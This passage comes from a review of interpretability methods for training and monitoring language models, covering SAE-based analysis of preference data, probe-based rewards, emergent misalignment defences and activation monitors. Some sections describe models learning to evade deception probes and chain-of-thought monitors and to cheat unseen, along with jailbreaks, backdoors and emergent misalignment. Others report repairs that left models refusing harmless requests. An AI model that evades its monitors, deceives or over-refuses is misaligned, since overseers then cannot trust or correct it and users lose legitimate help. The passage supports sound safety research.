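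This result is surprising because the Wikipedia filter selected claims by the same standard the researchers later used to score the models. The probe let through more claims that Wikipedia did not support, yet filtering with it produced more accurate models. Newman and colleagues conclude that training data should match what a model internally represents as true. A plausible reason is that training on claims the model does not represent as true teaches it to state things it does not know.

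The probe still relied on some outside knowledge, since its training labels came from the Wikipedia checker, but it needed labels for only 250 people, while the training set covered 7,207. The main experiment also lacked the simple baseline of asking the model whether each claim is true and keeping the claims it confirms.

### Reading a preference dataset through a model's features

A truth probe helps only if the developer already knows that truthfulness is the problem. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to find unknown faults in training data. The researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that is building the method into Silico, its platform for model developers. Because Goodfire has a commercial interest in the method, the choice of baselines is especially important.

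The experiments focused mainly on Dolci, a public dataset of 259,922 preference pairs from the Allen Institute for AI, which used it to train its Olmo models. Each pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to make the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. The model also learns any habits that happen to be more common in the chosen answers, such as flattery or bold type.

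To find these habits before training, Bhalla and colleagues proceeded as follows.

1. They trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, which they had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They then grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters.
2. They ran every chosen and rejected answer through the model and recorded which features were active.
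3. They sorted the pairs into 512 groups by topic, ignoring which answer was the chosen one.
4. For each pair, they scored every feature cluster. A feature counts as +1 if it is active only in the chosen answer, −1 if only in the rejected one and 0 otherwise, and the score is the average. In a cluster of ten features, four active only in the chosen answer and one only in the rejected answer give (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3.
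5. They compared the average score inside each topic group with the average outside it. This removes effects that run through the whole dataset, such as chosen answers being longer.
6. They kept differences that had the same sign in both halves of the data. A language model wrote labels for the clusters, and a person browsed the strongest results.

A large positive difference suggests that training will strengthen those features on that topic. A second version of the method starts from the prompts and compares the chosen answers with the rejected ones when a prompt contains a certain concept. Other researchers had already used SAEs to describe preference data, but Bhalla and colleagues also trained models on the data and checked the predictions.

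### What the R² of 0.9 measures

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a post that presents the research to potential customers, mainly claims that the method predicts, with an R² of 0.9, what DPO will teach a model. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for, so 1 would be perfect. To calculate it, the researchers collected the model's answers to prompts from Dolci before and after DPO and measured how much the activity of each feature cluster had changed. They then compared these changes with the ones predicted from the dataset.

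An R² of 0.9 is high, but the test favoured the method. The prompts came from the training dataset, and the same SAE supplied both the predictions and the outcomes. DPO also trains a model to move towards the chosen answers, so even a crude count of the differences between chosen and rejected answers should predict the outcomes to some degree. Bhalla and colleagues do not report how well such a count predicts them. The version that starts from prompts, which is better at isolating rare and specific faults, had an R² of 0.58. Many of its clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data.

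### Four ways to change what the model learns

Once they had found an unwanted habit, the researchers tried four ways to stop DPO from teaching it:

- *Data filtering* removes the pairs, or the individual words, that carry the habit.
- *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction during training that asks for the habit, so that the model has less reason to adopt it when the instruction is absent.
- *Activation steering* adds a vector for the habit during training and leaves it out afterwards.
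- *Reward shaping* changes the training objective itself.

Reward shaping adds a term to the DPO loss for each pair:

L = −log σ(βΔ + λ(s₊ − s₋))

Δ measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, and β is a fixed weight. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The scores s₊ and s₋ measure how strongly the habit appears in the activations for the chosen and the rejected answer, and λ sets the strength of the correction. At the start of training Δ is 0, and without a correction each pair's update to the model has a relative size of 0.5. If the habit is much stronger in the chosen answer and the added term is 2, the update shrinks to 0.12, because the habit already accounts for the preference. If the term is −2, the update grows to 0.88. Reward shaping can therefore strengthen a behaviour as well as suppress it.

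Formatting was a useful test because a program can count bold type, emojis and tables exactly. Reward shaping and removing individual words worked best, generally bringing formatting back towards its level before DPO with little loss of accuracy. Both did better than a text search that removed whole examples, although this comparison doesn't separate the effect of how the formatting habit was found from the effect of how much text was removed. Most corrections aimed at one kind of formatting also reduced the others. Corrections that used SAE features did this less, but they also had a weaker effect.

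### The safety regression

The most serious fault was that DPO on Dolci made models more willing to answer harmful requests. In many of the preference pairs responsible, the prompt presented a harmful request as fiction, the chosen answer complied, and the rejected answer refused. The same regression appeared in a 70-billion-parameter model trained on a different preference dataset, Tulu 3.

To repair the data, Bhalla and colleagues computed the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and used this "refusal direction" to score every answer. They then either removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer scored furthest above the chosen one, or used the scores for reward shaping. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of harmful responses on safety tests (lower is better) and the second is the share of harmless requests that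 the model answered (higher is better).

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 5% of pairs removed | Reward shaping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 88.8% | 21.7% / 98.8% | 15.6% / 96.0% | 4.0% / 84.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% / 89.6% | 13.2% / 98.0% | 5.8% / 93.2% | 1.4% / 80.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 90.0% | 14.3% / 100% | 5.1% / 97.6% | 3.4% / 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% / 88.4% | 19.7% / 97.6% | 5.0% / 94.0% | 0.3% / 85.6% |

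Both repairs worked, and accuracy on general tests stayed within about one point of ordinary DPO or improved. Reward shaping cut harmful responses the most, but three of the four models then refused more harmless requests than they had before DPO. Goodfire describes the repair as a gain in both safety and performance, without mentioning the extra refusals. Removing pairs looks like the better compromise, because it undid the whole regression in every model and they still answered more harmless requests than before DPO. The figures are somewhat flattering, since the paper reports the best setting of each method for each model.

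This is good evidence that repairing the data can make a model safer, but weaker evidence that the repair needed interpretability. The SAE revealed the fault, but standard safety tests also showed it after training. The repair used a simple difference between averages, not SAE features. A text classifier that recognises refusals could probably have found many of the same pairs. The researchers used one, WildGuard, to grade answers elsewhere in the study, but did not try it as a filter.

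### Invented links, flattery and dead fish

The version that starts from prompts found four stranger faults. When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the chosen answers contained many links, and the trained model learned to invent them. In a second cluster, the chosen answers praised confused questions about physics. Scores on general tests of flattery barely changed after DPO, so developers who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. A third cluster held requests for comic stories in which a character's flatulence kills the fish in a pond. The chosen answers told the stories in detail, while the rejected ones politely declined. The fourth cluster taught the model to recognise well-known benchmarks, which makes its later test scores less reliable.

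The researchers measured each behaviour on 100 prompts, using Llama-3.1-8B. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | Best text filter | Best method using activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented links | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Praise for nonsense physics (1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | – | 1.80 |
| Features of the fish stories (1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
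| Benchmarks identified | 8% | 25% | – | 23% |

None of these repairs came close to restoring the earlier behaviour. The best repair for links was a plain text search that removed every pair with a web address in the chosen answer. It undid 15% of the increase in links, while reward shaping undid 3%. Reward shaping undid 44% of the increase in physics flattery, but only the reduction in links was statistically reliable.

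Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such narrow behaviours are entangled with broader ones, so removing a few hundred pairs leaves others that teach related behaviour. The data for the earlier stage of fine-tuning, which these repairs did not change, also contained a larger set of similar fan fiction. Reward shaping did better when the data contained many examples of a trait. Strengthening a "poetic" style on about 6,400 creative-writing pairs raised the model's rating on a writing benchmark by 40 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 56% of direct comparisons, with no loss on reasoning tests.

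### The planted goblins

The researchers planted a fault so that they could test the repairs on one with a known cause. They rewrote about 5% of the answers in the earlier fine-tuning data to mention goblins, and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with new ones in which only the chosen answer mentioned them. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on one set of test prompts, and all four kinds of repair reduced this substantially.

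The paper's account supports Goodfire's claim that the method can fix a known fault, but not its claim that the method can find one. The researchers already knew about the goblins and built their vector from new pairs of answers that another language model had written with and without them. Searching the text for "goblin" would also have found most of the planted examples, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the method handles faults that are hard to describe in words.

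### Could a language model simply read the data?

The obvious alternative to this method is to give the preference pairs to a capable language model and ask what a model would learn from them. Goodfire claims that the feature-based method has an "important advantage" because a language model has to guess what training will do, while the features show it directly. Neither the post nor the paper reports a test of that claim.

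The test would have been practical, since the researchers had a language model read all 259,922 pairs for the poetry experiment and mark those with creative writing. But the language model was told which category to look for, which is easier than finding an unexpected fault. In a fair comparison, a language model would list the likely effects of each group of pairs, and the researchers would score its list against the trained model, as they did with the SAE's predictions.

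An SAE might still have an advantage with patterns that are too faint to notice in any single pair, or that a reader would not think to mention. The faults in Dolci do not show this, because they are easy to recognise once someone looks at the right pairs. The SAE was still valuable there because it directed attention to a few hundred of the 260,000 pairs. Anthropic has described a similar case, in which researchers traced Claude's unexplained switches between languages to faulty training data. Dolci, Llama and Olmo are all public, so researchers with no commercial interest in the result could run the missing comparison.

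## Experiments on guiding training with internal signals

Developers can also leave the training data unchanged and use the model's internals during training, either to score its answers or to alter its activations while the weights change. In principle, the finished model then needs neither a steering vector nor a monitor, but in the most ambitious experiment of this kind, much of the benefit still comes from a monitor.

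### Probes as a source of reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring is easy in mathematics, where a program can compare the result with the right one, but scoring factual accuracy takes more work because someone has to look up every claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, the company that also produced the study of preference data, replaced the lookup with probes. They trained Google's open model Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims in long answers about subjects such as biology, law and history.

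A larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used web searches to check the claims in Gemma's answers and graded Gemma's attempts to correct the false ones. The researchers then trained four probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce these judgements.

1. A localisation probe marks each stretch of text that makes a single checkable claim.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false, and flags it if the estimate is 0.7 or more.
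3. The model looks at the flagged claim again in a separate context. It chooses to keep, correct or retract the claim, and writes a sentence to go after it, such as "actually, let me check that", followed by the correction.
4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads that sentence. A third probe (for corrections) or a fourth (for retractions) reads the copy's activations and estimates the probability that the sentence resolves the error. This estimate is the reward.

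The original Gemma also checks whether each sentence is readable and specific. Unreadable sentences score −0.2 and vague ones score 0, whatever the probe's estimate. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers capped the reward for retractions at 0.65 and adjusted it during training to keep corrections and retractions at a ratio of about 60 to 40.

### Where the 58% comes from

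The headline result is a 58% fall in hallucinations, which combines three effects, two of which account for 45 percentage points. An average answer from the original model contained 17.5 false claims out of about 64. After training, the model made 15.8 without any help, a fall of 10%. When the system inserted corrections into the text as the model wrote, the number dropped to 9.6, a further 35 points, because the model made fewer errors after reading a correction.

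The last 12.5 points come from the corrections. On average, the model corrected or retracted 3.1 of the 9.6 false claims but wrongly withdrew 0.9 correct ones. That leaves 9.6 − 3.1 + 0.9 = 7.4 errors. The 3.1 false claims still appear in the answer, each followed by its correction.

| Set-up | Fewer errors without help | Errors avoided after corrections | Errors fixed (net) | Total reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
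| Original model with the monitor | 0% | 25.9% | 5.0% | 30.9% |
| Trained model, corrections kept out of the text | 10.0% | 0% | 21.3% | 31.4% |
| Trained model, corrections in the text | 10.0% | 34.7% | 11.8% | 56.6% |
| Same, best of 32 proposed corrections | 10.0% | 35.4% | 12.5% | 58.0% |

The most important comparison is in the first row, where the same monitor cut hallucinations by 31% with a model that had received no extra training. Training therefore added about 26 points, before any selection among 32 proposals. Without the probes, the trained model gives only a 10% reduction, so most of the result is a safer system rather than a better model.

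It is also unclear how much the effect of the inserted corrections depends on the probes finding the right claims. The original model resolved only about 21% of the false claims that the monitor caught, yet its later errors fell by a quarter. Perhaps any interruption of this kind makes a model more careful. Inserting corrections at random places would test this, but Prasad and colleagues report no such test.

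Training also made the model defer too much to the monitor. The original model kept about 38% of the correct claims that the monitor wrongly flagged, and the trained model kept almost none. This happened because the reward scheme gives no credit for keeping a claim.

Other side effects were small. The trained model made as many claims as before when it wrote without interruptions, and Gemini preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 50.9% of the time. The trained model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and most other scores moved by less than a point. With corrections in the text, about 3% of answers went off course. In one, the model was explaining a real Supreme Court case when it wrongly said it had never heard of the case, and it then kept retracting its own statements.

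### Cheaper than a judge, but against which baseline?

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064 for the same job, at 32,768 answers per step and $35 per thousand searches. That is the source of the claim that probes are 90 times cheaper. (Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a post about the paper, gives roughly $2,500 for the entire run, which does not fit the paper's figure.)

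The comparison leaves out the cost of labelling. Gemini graded about 659,000 corrections and retractions to produce training data for the two reward probes. At the same price, and with one search per label, this would have cost about $23,000. Even with that included, the probes would be more than ten times cheaper, and developers could reuse them in later runs.

A simpler baseline is to have Gemma grade its own corrections from 1 to 10. Choosing the best of 256 proposals by these grades resolved 22% of the errors that the monitor had caught in the untrained model's answers, compared with 34% using the probes and 17% with a single proposal. This is good evidence that the activations contain information that the model does not put into words when asked.

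The evidence on training is more limited. In an early version of the project, Prasad and colleagues trained a model on its own grades, and it hallucinated more than before. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correction data raised the rate of successful corrections by only 2 to 4%. They did not repeat either experiment with the final set-up, and nobody has compared the probes with a smaller training run that uses Gemini as the judge.

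### Does training against a detector teach a model to evade it?

Many safety researchers object to this whole approach because rewarding a model for passing a detector may teach it to pass without behaving better. Developers could then no longer rely on the detector to reveal the bad behavior that remains.

The danger is clearest when developers put a probe directly into the training objective. Suppose the probe's score for deception rises with w·h, where h is the activation and w is the probe's direction. Training can lower this score by shifting h slightly against w, and the model can still deceive people. Goodfire's essay on its research plan, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, acknowledges that naive training against a probe fails in this way.

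The frozen copy closes this route. The reward r depends only on the text y that the model writes, and each update has roughly this form:

change in weights ∝ r(y) ∇log P(y)

P(y) is the probability that the model writes y. The reward makes some texts more likely and others less likely, but it has no term for the model's activations, so hiding something in them does not increase the reward.

The results fit this argument. The monitor caught 62% of false claims in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's. When the researchers used the reward probes to choose among 32 proposals, about 55% of the errors that the monitor had caught were resolved, whether the probes read the frozen copy or the trained model. The success rate, as graded by Gemini, also rose from 17% to 52% during training, so the model was not merely learning to score well on the probes.

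A model can still learn to write wrong sentences that look right to the frozen copy. Gemini's grades only partly check for this, since the probes were trained on Gemini's grades and may share its mistakes. But the researchers also checked more than 500 examples by hand. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might change the outcome.

Other research shows that both kinds of evasion are possible. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would fool probes for harmfulness, and could often cut the detection rate from 100% to 0% while the model still complied with 90% of harmful requests. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model penalised for writing down its plans to cheat learned to cheat without writing them down.

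The closest test is *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained models against deception probes on programming tasks where cheating was rewarded. During reinforcement learning, the models' activations changed in ways that made the probes worse at detecting deception, whether or not the models were penalized for being flagged. The penalty encouraged models to evade the probe in a different way, by writing justifications for their cheating that kept it from being flagged. Combining a strong penalty with a strong limit on how much training could change the model produced honest models.

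Hallucination is probably an easy case for the frozen-copy design. A model that gets a date wrong usually gains nothing by hiding the error, whereas a model that cheats on a task gains the reward. The Goodfire result therefore shows that probes can still work after a model is trained on reward from them, but it provides little evidence about deception.

Goodfire also proposes training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another. This helps only if the two sets fail independently. Two probes that rely on the same direction in the activations could stop working at the same time.

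### Emergent misalignment and OpenAI's persona features

Goodfire's guiding principle is "not fighting gradient descent", because when training pushes a model to learn something, the model tends to learn it in a way that gets around any obstacle. Goodfire drew partly on two methods that change activations during training. Researchers have tested both on emergent misalignment, in which bad training in a narrow area makes a model behave badly in general.

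Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned models on programming answers that contained hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. Later studies produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice and even on unpopular tastes in art.

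In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside GPT-4o by using a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after the bad fine-tuning. They found a few features that had become stronger. The most important was a "toxic persona" feature, which normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned model behave better. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues calculated in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) that steering these features removed about 85% of the general misalignment.

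The OpenAI team also found a simpler remedy. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour almost completely, without using the persona feature or requiring anyone to locate it. Mixing safe examples into fine-tuning was already a common defence by 2024. By Orgad and colleagues' standard, the remedy does not count as an action that depended on the insight.

The finding did offer an explanation for why so little data is enough. On this account, the bad training had mostly strengthened a character the model could already represent. The finding also gives an early warning, because in some models the feature became more active before the standard test questions revealed any misalignment. At that stage, a developer who ran only those questions would have no reason to apply the remedy.

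### Preventative steering

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method. A persona vector for evil is a steering vector built from the average difference between a model's activations under an "evil" instruction and under a helpful one. Preventative steering adds a multiple of this vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. If the training data reward a shift of 5 units in the evil direction and the developer supplies those 5 units, training doesn't have to change the weights to produce them, and the shift disappears when the developer removes the vector. The paper reported that this limited the growth of bad traits with little or no loss on MMLU. The Goodfire researchers also tried preventative steering on preference data.

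Kaczér and colleagues, who were not involved in that work, compared the method with several alternatives. One was inoculation prompting, with the instruction "You are an evil, malicious assistant". Another was the KL penalty, a penalty on departures from the model's original predictions. Others added 5% ordinary, harmless examples to the data. LDIFS, a penalty on changes to the model's activations, had almost no effect on general misalignment and is not in the table.

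The table gives averages over four bad datasets (code, law, medicine and security) for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The third column shows how often the model repeated the bad behaviour in the subject it was trained on, which indicates whether a defence lets a model learn what is in the data. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which a smaller model learned mathematics through reinforcement learning.

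| Defence during training | Misaligned answers in general | Incoherent answers in general | Narrow behaviour learned | Maths accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 90.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 91.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 87.7% |
| Random harmless examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 91.3% |
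| Selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | – |

Preventative steering had the lowest rate of general misalignment and far fewer incoherent answers than the two data methods. It did no harm in ordinary fine-tuning on harmless tasks, and it raised accuracy on questions in Faroese from 41.6% to 48.8%. But it was harmful in reinforcement learning, where the small model's mathematics score fell from 66.3% before training to 38.3% after training with the vector. A vector a fifth as strong cancelled the benefit of training. A likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its own training examples, and the vector makes those examples worse.

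Selected harmless examples did nearly as well without blocking what the model was meant to learn. To choose them, Kaczér and colleagues looked for answers that deliberately misaligned models found much less likely than the original model did:

s = (L_misaligned − L_original) / (L_original + ε)

L is the average error in predicting the answer, and ε is a small constant that keeps the ratio stable. The researchers then removed refusals, which would otherwise dominate the selection. The method needs no activations, but it needs a few misaligned models for comparison. The researchers invented the method themselves. Each result on misalignment comes from a single run, so the gap between 0.8% and 1.0% means little.

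The vector's clearest advantage is over inoculation prompting, but it may not last, because inoculation prompting worked much better on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights than on the 7-billion version. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that developers of leading models already use inoculation prompting. It also reports that mixing in a model's reports about itself, which likewise involves only text, worked even better than inoculation prompting on GPT-4.1.

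### Concept ablation fine-tuning

The other method removes a concept instead of adding it. In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, a researcher examines directions in a model's activations, picks out those that represent something the model should not learn to rely on, and removes them throughout training:

h′ = h − VVᵀh

The columns of V are the unwanted directions, which are at right angles to one another and have length 1. During training, the model has to solve the task without these directions, and afterwards it runs normally. SHIFT repaired the biased profession classifier in much the same way, by ablating features about gender and then retraining the classifier. Casademunt and colleagues applied the procedure to a whole language model while training it on insecure code. This cut misaligned answers by a factor of ten, with no loss on the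 coding task and no change to the training data.

Whether features are ablated during training or at run time can matter a great deal. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studied a model that had learned an unwanted behaviour from texts warning against it and showed that behaviour 88% of the time. Setting four related features to zero at run time had no effect, but fine-tuning with those features at zero reduced the rate to 0%, with a modest loss on a programming test. The paper attributes the run-time failure to other pathways making up for the missing features.

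A control experiment in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) suggests that the choice of concepts also matters. The study's model uses hospital notes to predict patient deaths. Blocking features related to irrelevant artifacts during fine-tuning improved its predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. So the gain did not come simply from training with fewer features.

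These experiments do not compare concept ablation with the obvious alternative of adding a few harmless examples, and Kaczér and colleagues did not include concept ablation in their comparison. Casademunt and colleagues designed concept ablation, like SHIFT, for cases where such examples are hard to obtain. Unlike data methods, ablating a whole concept also discards whatever useful information it carries. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* points out this problem and proposes removing only the misleading link between the concept and the task.

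### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training looks for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains the model to resist them. Finding such prompts is slow, and the search can miss whole kinds of attack. Latent adversarial training attacks the activations directly:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, h + δ) ]

For each example, an inner search finds the change δ to the activations, no larger than ε, that pushes the model hardest towards bad behaviour. The outer step then adjusts the weights θ so the model behaves well despite the change. A small δ can stand in for many prompts, including ones nobody has thought of.

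In 2024, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues tested a version in which δ is chosen to elicit a particular harmful behaviour. Against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), it outperformed R2D2, a strong form of adversarial training that searches for prompts, while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. It also helped to remove backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger, without using the trigger. Scores on general tests fell only slightly.

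These comparisons are stronger than most in this field, but the method relies little on findings about what models represent. An optimiser picks δ, and researchers don't need to know what it means. The method shares with interpretability research the idea that behaviours correspond to directions in activation space, which makes attacks there more efficient than attacks on text. Like LoReFT, it treats activations as a convenient place to intervene.

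### Which methods automated researchers choose

The record is hard to judge because the inventors of a technique usually choose the tests for it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides an unusual check, because AI agents with no technique of their own to promote did the research. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They could use almost any training method that took about 30 minutes on one processor and did not copy a stronger model.

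The best methods reduced all ten faults and worked on tests that the agents had never seen. Experienced human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults. On those seven, the methods beat the best human ideas, although the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

Most of the 1,601 proposals did not intervene on activations. Ordinary fine-tuning was the main method in 56% and preference optimisation in 28%, while 24% added some form of activation steering. The choice of method varied widely by fault. For power seeking, 95% of proposals used preference optimisation. For jailbreaks, the agents combined safety training with edits to the "refusal direction" in the model's activations.

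Internal methods have had their clearest success in reducing sycophancy. The winning method steers a copy of the model away from the direction associated with agreeing too readily, then trains the original to reproduce the copy's predictions. This builds the effect of steering into the original's weights, so no steering is needed at run time. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with some techniques forbidden. They scored each method by the geometric mean, across three tests, of the share of the possible improvement it achieved.

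| What the agents could use | Best score |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning on any data they could construct | 4.5% |
| The same, plus matching the predictions of an unsteered copy | 18.7% |
| Anything, including steering | 26.4% |

Most of the gain came from learning from a copy. The last step added 7.7 points, which Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to steering, since 74% of the proposals in the unrestricted search used it. But that step also allowed other techniques, and each row is a single search, so steering's exact share of those points is uncertain.

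The winning method for deception achieved 82% of the possible improvement without reading or changing any activations. It trained a model to give the same answer under pressure that it gave to a neutral question. An interpretability finding still influenced the design. The agent trained only the attention layers, though nobody tested whether this restriction helped. It justified the choice by citing the 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues on feed-forward layers, which Orgad and colleagues had rated low for actionability.

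The agents' choices are imperfect evidence about which techniques are best. The agents began each search with a literature review and tended to settle on whatever approach dominated that literature. Scores for following instructions also fell under the winning methods for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the test was too small to rule out real damage.

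In a separate trial, Chen and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 5 create training data, but not new training methods, for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples brought the model's alignment score to 65%, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

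## Activation monitors: comparisons and deployment

Goodfire's hallucination experiment used probes as a training reward, but developers more often use them to monitor a finished model. A monitor reads the model's activations as the model runs and flags requests or answers that look harmful. Google and Anthropic both use such probes, which makes monitoring the clearest case of developers reading model internals in a commercial product.

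### Why a probe is cheap

A company can also screen conversations by having a second language model read them. That model has to process every token again, which could double the cost if it is as capable as the first. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed, and adds only this:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, and the direction w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the text is harmful.

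*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the computation needed to run a probe and a separate language model. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, a probe that reads every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

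### Google DeepMind's test of SAEs

A probe can use either a model's raw activations or the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts from them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a comparison of the two for detecting harmful intent. They expected SAE-based probes to do better under distribution shift, because a probe built from a few recognisable concepts should be less able to learn spurious cues.

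The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts, using activations from Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and some harmless ones contained a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such as its word count. A second set of 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were absent from training. The score is AxBench's detection metric, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

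The linear probe on raw activations scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new kinds. No single SAE feature could separate even the training prompts. Probes with about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

Part of the explanation is that SAEs lose information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations reduced the drop on new prompts to 0.039. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help much.

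The test covered one concept, and the baseline scored 0.999, so the test could show whether SAEs matched the baseline but not whether they could beat it. SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two kinds of training prompt responded to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar cues from the data, which probably helped the linear probe too.

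After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained failures, but they doubted that SAEs would transform the field and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Two of the researchers also worked on the DeepMind test, so the studies are not fully independent. The team collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task, they built SAE probes from the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

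The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of five ordinary methods would improve results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test. An SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly when SAE probes were included.

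The researchers also tested whether SAEs help when data are poor, repeating the comparison with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, and with up to half the labels wrong. SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain in any of these conditions, and they often did worse under distribution shift. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99 in English text, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the phrase into French.

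Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute this to a weak baseline. When their own SAE probes used only the last token, they beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could combine information from all tokens, as in Anthropic's study. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also had a good way of combining tokens.

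They found the same pattern when they used SAEs to look for faults in data. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a feature for punctuation separated the two classes surprisingly well, because the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A feature for ungrammatical text also led them to sentences that a well-known grammar dataset had wrongly labelled as correct. In both cases, they could get the same insight from an ordinary probe by looking at the texts on which it was most active.

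These baselines matched the SAEs, but the researchers ran them only after the SAE had shown what to look for. The grammar feature also did considerably better than an ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences. The study shows that SAEs are not necessary for finding such faults, but it does not measure which method would help a researcher find them sooner.

### Do SAEs find the right features?

SAEs may do poorly because they do not find the features a model uses. Nobody has a list of those features for a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations and counted how many of the features each one recovered.

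In the more realistic version, where some features are far more common than others, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Yet all four accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, which researchers might take as a sign of success. They had mostly found the common features and missed the rare ones, which is discouraging for safety because dangerous behaviour is usually rare. The choice of design also matters a great deal, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, while the other three recovered almost none.

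Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models with some of the SAEs' parts kept random. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. In one version, training could turn each feature's direction by up to 37 degrees from its random start, so the directions were not completely random. Even so, a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's real features.

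### The reply: SAEs for unknown concepts

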